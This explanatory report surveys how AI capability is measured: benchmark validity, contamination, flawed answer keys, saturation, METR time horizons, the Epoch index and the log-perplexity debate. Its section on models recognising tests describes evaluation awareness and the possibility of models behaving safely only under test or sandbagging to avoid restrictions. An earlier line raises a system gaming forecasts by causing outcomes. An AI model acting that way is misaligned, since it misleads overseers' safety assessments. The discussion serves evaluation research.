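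Being superhuman at many tasks also achieves less if the remaining tasks delay the whole project. Suppose a project normally takes ten years and a system does 80% of the work instantly. If people must do the other 20% at their usual pace, the project still takes two years. That is five times as fast, which falls short of the roughly tenfold speedup that Genewein and colleagues ask for. The missing skills would therefore matter more than their share of a list of tasks suggests, which is a good reason for the "virtually all" in stricter definitions.

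A system can also be superhuman through breadth alone. Genewein and colleagues say that a system with expert ability across a broad set of tasks, but no better than an expert at any of them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between what they call AGI and ASI. No person is an expert in all of surgery, tax law, materials science and Japanese poetry, and a system with that range could see connections that separate experts would miss.

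### Measuring ability beyond the human range

Once an AI system outperforms every human at a task, its percentile among humans cannot rise any further. Around the start of 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games of Go against leading professionals. A newer DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, later won 89 of 100 games against Master. Both programs were better than any human player, so a percentile scale would rate them as equal.

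Scales based on expert performance can run out too. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes rating systems on ten qualities, such as planning and memory, and also measuring how fast they improve themselves. Each raw result r becomes a score of

(r − L) / (U − L)

where L is a strong baseline and U is a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. Anything above 1 counts as 1. With L at 20 and U at 80, raw results of 80 and 160 both score 1, and the difference between the two systems disappears. Chojecki also offers a proof that an agent that improves itself fast enough will eventually become superintelligent, but scores capped in this way couldn't show how far past the experts it had gone.

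Human graders are also unreliable when the systems they grade understand a subject better than they do. Suppose two AI systems understand economics better than any economist, and each writes a plan for reducing unemployment. A panel of economists could catch obvious mistakes, but if the plans differed on a point that no human understood, the panel would have to choose the one that sounded more convincing. A third AI could grade the plans, but then someone would have to show that its judgments were right.

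**Head-to-head contests** avoid the need for a human standard. The Elo system, which chess players use, turns the results into ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins out of 100 correspond to a lead of about 363 points. The scale can keep rising until programs play perfectly. But it measures only who beats whom, and a lead of 363 points at Go has no known value in medicine or engineering. Even the ranking can mislead. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that usually beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting a blind spot, yet their program lost to amateurs. Contests also need a clear winner, as in a game or an attempt to break into a defended computer network. If two systems compete to write the better essay, someone has to judge it, and the problem with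 graders returns.

**Tasks with answers that are easy to check** let people confirm results they could never have found themselves. A calculator can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer, and for numbers with many hundreds of digits it can be practically impossible. Computers can likewise check formal proofs, which AI systems now produce in large numbers. Testing AI systems on such tasks leaves out work that can't be checked quickly, such as running a school well or deciding whether a treaty is fair. It also doesn't measure whether a system can tell which problems are worth solving. Failures are hard to interpret because the problem may have no solution, and a success is strong evidence of superhuman ability only if capable people had already tried hard and failed.

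Forecasts can also test a system on politics, business and other subjects where nobody can check an answer in advance. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If a system gives an 80% chance to an event that then occurs, its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A person who said 60% gets 0.16, which is worse. Averaged over many questions, these scores can show that a system predicts better than the best human forecasters, even if nobody understands how.

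Forecasting accuracy also has a limit, because some events are close to random. The best anyone can do on fair coin tosses is to say 50% every time, for a Brier score of 0.25, so a superintelligence would score no better than a child who gave the same answer. Long-range forecasts also take a long time to score, and nobody can check advice against what would have happened under a different decision. A system with enough influence could get good scores by making its predictions come true.

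## What does a benchmark score tell us?

Applying the definitions above requires testing systems, and most available tests are benchmarks. A benchmark score shows how many tasks a system got right on one occasion. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the system is good at mathematics.

Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 school maths problems. To conclude that it is good at school maths, we have to assume that the 200 problems represent the subject fairly, that the official answers are right, that the model hadn't seen the problems before, and that the result wasn't luck or the best of many attempts. For each assumption, researchers have found benchmarks that violate it, and they have often measured by how much.

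### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that tests of "general" ability lack it. One of their cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs whose creators hoped to map the entire world of objects. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Another is GLUE, a test of "general language understanding". Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. The tasks they kept were all about single sentences or pairs of sentences. In 2021, Microsoft nevertheless called beating the human score on GLUE's harder successor "an important milestone toward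 general AI".

Raji and colleagues conclude that no finite set of data can measure general ability. Taken literally, that would also rule out school exams, which only sample a subject. A sample supports a broader claim only if someone has defined what it is a sample of. Examiners start from a syllabus, which defines the subject, but the creators of ImageNet and GLUE had nothing equivalent.

Many later benchmarks have the same weakness. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

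| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered concepts that experts disagree about, such as harmlessness. About 27% of the benchmarks included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain, which can subtly distort results. For example, the American maths competition AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that scores well on AIME may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers. The percentages in the table are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between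 chance and perfect.

Researchers can also check construct validity from the scores themselves. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight with unreliable or saturated results, and found that the rankings often didn't follow this pattern. A single estimate of each model's ability predicted its answers to individual questions about as well as separate estimates for reasoning and knowledge. The grading method also mattered, as tests graded by another AI model tended to agree with one another even when they were supposed to measure different things.

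One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it misread the text. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

The results from Desai and colleagues mean that a high score on a "reasoning" test is weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Larger models tend to be better at everything, and this alone may explain the results, since Desai and colleagues did not correct for it. It may also explain the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

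### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. Developers may download a test's files along with the rest of the internet, or collect blog posts that explain the solutions. They may also train a model on practice questions that resemble the test, or deliberately train it on the test itself to get a higher score.

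Developers can search their own training data for overlaps with test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, gives a typical procedure. Its developers first looked for five-word sequences shared with test questions, giving more weight to rare ones. To catch rewordings, they then converted questions into lists of numbers that represent meaning and looked for close matches. They counted a match as contamination only if it asked for the same thing as the test question.

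The second step is necessary because deleting exact copies does not remove everything that could lead a model to the right answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points to paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions.

Outsiders usually can't see the training data, but they can write a fresh version of a test and compare scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems from 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems needed about as many steps as the old ones and had answers of similar size. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly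 more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops (a correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had therefore made some models look better at school maths than they were, but it didn't account for all of their ability.

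A fresh copy of a benchmark can also miss some contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained models on reworded versions of some of a benchmark's questions. Their scores also rose on the benchmark's other questions, but not on related benchmarks, so the models seem to have got better at that style of question. Since Zhang and colleagues copied the style of GSM8k, a model with such a narrow skill might have done equally well on the original and the copy. Researchers can look for this with tests that alter a problem's details or structure, but those tests raise further questions about reasoning.

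Another way to check whether a model has seen a test is to prompt it to reproduce the test's contents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each of 500 real software bugs, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. For at least some bugs, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a bug's identification number. This shows that the models had seen part of the test, but not how many points that added to their scores.

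### Errors in the answer key

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects from history to genetics, was the standard measure of a language model's knowledge for several years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. A model that knew every correct answer would therefore score only about 93%, and a score well above that would suggest it had memorised the answer key.

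Errors are likely to be more common in tests designed to be hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 successor to MMLU, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the others. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions therefore rises from 5% to 21%.

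In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's own team later found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions. Even the lower figure is much larger than most differences between leading models' scores.

Software tests can also reject good answers. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the test looked for a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the instructions. If none of the flawed tasks could be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The record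 at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it could not have exceeded about 70% if every broken task rejected correct work. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix can pass, so errors in a benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them.

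### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI, shows how quickly this can happen. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch once suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

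| Date | Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best available | Original | About 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first and last scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), but *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for July 2025. The other two scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and its later report on Claude Fable 5. Astra also solved the only problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

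Some of the improvement came from repairs to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. But the repairs can't explain most of the rise, because scores kept climbing on the revised version, from about 75% for GPT-5.5 in June to 97.6% for Astra three months later.

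Tier 4 has only one unsolved problem left, so it can't measure how much better the next model is.

### How much of a score is luck?

If a test's questions are a random sample from a large pool, the usual formula for the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 80% on 200 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so it runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Halving the margin would take 800 questions.

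Suppose a second model gets 85% on the same 200 questions, which is ten more correct answers. Whether this lead means much depends on how many questions only one of the two models gets right, which a table of overall scores doesn't show. If there are 14 such questions and the second model gets 12 of them right, the standard error of the lead is 1.8 points, and the lead is probably real. If there are 50 and the second model gets 30 right, the standard error is 3.5 points, and a five-point lead could easily be luck.

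The formula covers only luck in the choice of questions. A model can also give different answers to the same question. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight at least once, so a company could have reported either 13% or 17%, depending on whether it counted one attempt or two.

### Selective reporting and leaderboards

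Companies can usually choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on a 200-question test, and each would score 80% on average. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 84%, and the company will be tempted to announce that one. The gap is smaller when the versions tend to miss the same questions.

Companies can also choose the test settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch in which one model's score on a set of difficult science questions varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Another model scored about 80% through some companies' servers and under 40% through others, partly because some servers returned empty or cut-off answers. Changing the harness can matter just as much. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've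 entered the AGI era*, Astra's headline score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles fell to 62.7% with the standard harness.

Reported scores can differ without anyone being dishonest. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed in between. Still, readers of the announcement couldn't have known that the released model would do much worse.

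Public leaderboards make this problem worse because they reward developers for raising a particular score. Zhang and colleagues tested several little-known models from near the top of one popular leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on the public test. Raji and colleagues cite an older case, in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing.

### Comparisons with people

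Whether AI has reached "human level" on a benchmark depends heavily on which humans took it. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU reported a score of 34.5% for online workers with no special training and estimated that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was better than the online workers but far worse than the experts. The expert figure was also partly guesswork, because it combined results from real exams with estimates where no results could be found.

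A benchmark score also depends on the test conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and models under matched conditions, which would rule out comparing a person who has only a pencil with a model that can run code, or a carefully prepared model with bored workers rushing to finish.

Good comparisons between models and people are expensive, which may be why only a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review made any. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at the minimum rate paid by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. One attempt wouldn't show how much people's performance varies, and few experienced programmers could spare the month it would take.

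### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models and people to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Current models may well do better.

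OpenAI found an example in its work on SWE-bench Verified. While fixing a bug, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It also reproduced a detail from its training, that a later version of the software had an "edit_only" option. The hidden tests required this option, but the instructions didn't clearly specify it.

Whether a model recognises a test matters more for measuring its behaviour than for measuring its ability. A student who knows they are taking an exam still has to solve the problems. But a model that behaves safely only when it recognises a test would get a misleadingly good safety score. A model could also hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that a high score on a test of dangerous skills would lead to restrictions. Needham and colleagues showed that models can recognise tests, but not that they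 change their behaviour when they do.

### The case for benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmark scores contain information about ability. Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension rank models in similar ways, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on another. The same result casts doubt on the tests' labels, but someone choosing between two models for general office work may not need to know whether the higher-scoring one reasons better or knows more.

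Benchmarks also have to be compared with alternatives such as demonstrations and personal impressions. Raji and colleagues recount that before the mid-1980s, speech recognition researchers had no common way to check whether a new idea worked. The US defence research agency DARPA then sponsored shared tests with fixed data and an independent scorer. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour, and small improvements added up. Raji and colleagues do not object to tests like these, because turning speech into text is a well-defined task.

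Several of the faults can be repaired. Private questions make contamination much less likely, and the original Tier 4 allowed a rough check of whether they work. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 private problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). There is therefore no sign that OpenAI's access helped the model, though eight solved problems are too few to rule it out. Audits can fix answer keys, and AI now reduces the work involved. Epoch used AI models to find suspicious FrontierMath problems before mathematicians checked them. New problems can relieve saturation for a while, and Epoch has added a set of 68 unsolved problems, of which Astra solved two.

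But private questions are harder for outsiders to check. Errors remained in FrontierMath for more than a year even though expert mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems. OpenAI, which had unusual access, helped to find the errors. Private questions also don't stay completely secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. Zhang and colleagues held back a few GSM1k problems entirely in case the rest leaked this way.

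None of these repairs does much for construct validity. If a "reasoning" test mostly measures knowledge, a private version with a perfect answer key will mostly measure knowledge too. Private tests also tend to use tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers, but Lee points out that people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, because they were tested on different questions. This is one reason researchers have tried to combine many benchmarks into a single measure.

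## Can many results be combined into one measure of capability?

Benchmarks saturate quickly, so old and new models have often taken different tests and their scores can't be compared directly. Researchers have proposed three general measures to solve this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks statistically. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, without using tasks. The choice of measure began to matter in practice in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using log-perplexity to limit AI development and Anthropic's chief scientist objected.

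### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory is a statistical method for scoring exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on the same scale, so that 60% on a hard paper can count for more than 80% on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

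1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model scores 73% if its capability is 1 above the difficulty and 95% if it is 3 above. Going from 3 above to 5 above adds only about 4 percentage points, because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula for chess, with the benchmark as the opponent. With a steeper slope, models go from failing the benchmark to saturating it over a smaller range of capability.

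Models that took both an old test and a new one let us place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one, and a new model scores 73% on the hard one. Suppose also that all slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. The old model is then at 0 and the middle model at about 3. Since the middle model got 27% on the hard test, that test must be 1 unit above it, at 4. The new model got 73% on the hard test, so it is 1 unit above the test, at 5. The old and new models have never taken the same test, but the formula predicts that the new one would get over 99% on the easy test and the old one under 2% on the hard one.

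Ho and colleagues combined scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models into one measure of capability. They kept the cost low by using existing scores instead of running new tests.

The example is sensitive to error in the middle model's score of 95%. If its true score were 98%, it would be at 3.9 instead of 3, and everything above it would move up by nearly one unit. On a 200-question test, that difference is six answers. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If only 93% of the official answers are right, a model that answers every question correctly appears to have a lead of just 2.6. Many overlapping tests help because some of these errors cancel out.

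The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. In the paper's units, leading models improved by about 0.6 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public index uses much smaller units. On that index, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. For other models, the rise was 6 points a year. The estimates are not precise enough to rank close competitors. For example, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (range 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 at 152 (range 149 to 157).

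A steady 14 points a year sounds like linear progress, but the index can't establish that. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI provides one. The formula itself illustrates the problem. With a slope of 1, it is equivalent to

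e^C / (e^C + e^D)

We could just as well define the model's capability as e^C. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the steady rise would become exponential growth. Ho and colleagues hope to use the index as an early warning that AI is speeding up its own development, and in simulated data they could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. A sudden change like that would show up on any smooth rescaling, but a gradual one might not.

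A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. Two models could both score 150, one because it is excellent at mathematics and the other because it is good with images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is an oversimplification. A high rank doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

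### METR's time horizon

Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. METR instead measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person, so the result is in hours and minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty, the curve is

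chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. If k is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, 67% on a four-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task.

At the 80% horizon, the chance of success is 0.8, so (t/h)^k = 1/4 and t = h / 4^(1/k). The table shows t for h = 8 hours and two assumed slopes.

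| Success rate | Task length if k = 1 | Task length if k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The second slope is close to the k of about 0.8 implied by METR's original figures for GPT-5, which the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The bottom row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

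The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

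In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold a year.

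METR needed harder tasks because it can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and models were passing nearly all the old ones. In February 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they would take people. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version.

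The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as individual scores. That January version had 228 tasks instead of 170. On mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks were better but probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions did not measure quite the same thing.

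Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain times and for people who tried a task and failed. METR's averages leave out those failures, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

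### Does the time horizon apply to real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Its November update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

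Data from inside AI companies raises a similar doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve passes through both points with a k of 0.66. The 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and one of nine minutes for Google. It calculates that 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

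METR's measurements could still be right. METR says its times suit a new employee or an outside contractor, because the people it pays don't know the project. OpenAI's estimates presumably assume its own staff. People familiar with the work might be up to ten times as fast, which would explain most of the difference at 50% success, where 27 hours is about 12 times 2.2 hours.

The gap is wider at 80% because the curve for OpenAI's tasks is flatter. On a flat curve, agents fail many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so task length predicts success poorly. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the software that runs its models. A company planning to use agents would learn more from those two percentages than from any horizon.

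### Log-perplexity

A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.03. Most of that comes from the third token, because being confidently wrong is expensive. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity itself is e^L, here about 2.8, which means that the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

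Better prediction also allows better compression. A program can store likely tokens in very few bits and use longer codes for unlikely ones, so a model with lower log-perplexity can compress the same text into a smaller file.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a late November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's own results. The table includes two more figures from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts the figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

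| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought |
| About 0.76 | 47% | After an upgrade, a model began solving long-standing open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

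Pachocki argues that the first stage of training, called pretraining, creates most of a model's abilities, and that later techniques mainly draw them out. Benchmarks go out of date, and giving GPT-2 a modern one would make little sense, but prediction error should remain informative. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's post did not set a first limit or a date.

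A limit on loss has an advantage over one on training compute because it would also catch models that improved through more efficient training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They were therefore below the compute threshold in California's law on frontier models, even though some were among the best in the world.

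Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

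How to read the numbers depends on the floor, the level below which error cannot fall. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if the floor is 0.30.

OpenAI's test data comes from its own internal code, which Pachocki admits is a poor guide to the general ability of older models like GPT-3. A single average can also hide large differences between kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised the usual practice of reporting perplexity on one mixed dataset, and built *Paloma*, a benchmark that divides text into 546 domains.

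Even scores from the same company may not be comparable over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method splits a passage into 120 tokens instead of 130, an equally good model's average loss per token rises from, say, 1.00 to 1.08. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its graph understates the progress between those models. Mowshowitz also observes that the graph shows little improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 could do a great deal that GPT-4 couldn't, so either pretraining loss did not reflect most of the progress in that period or the measurements are flawed.

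### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. The two companies' curves can't show which company is ahead, because each uses its own data and units. Kaplan says that only the curves' shapes are comparable, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

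Kaplan's main evidence comes from setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

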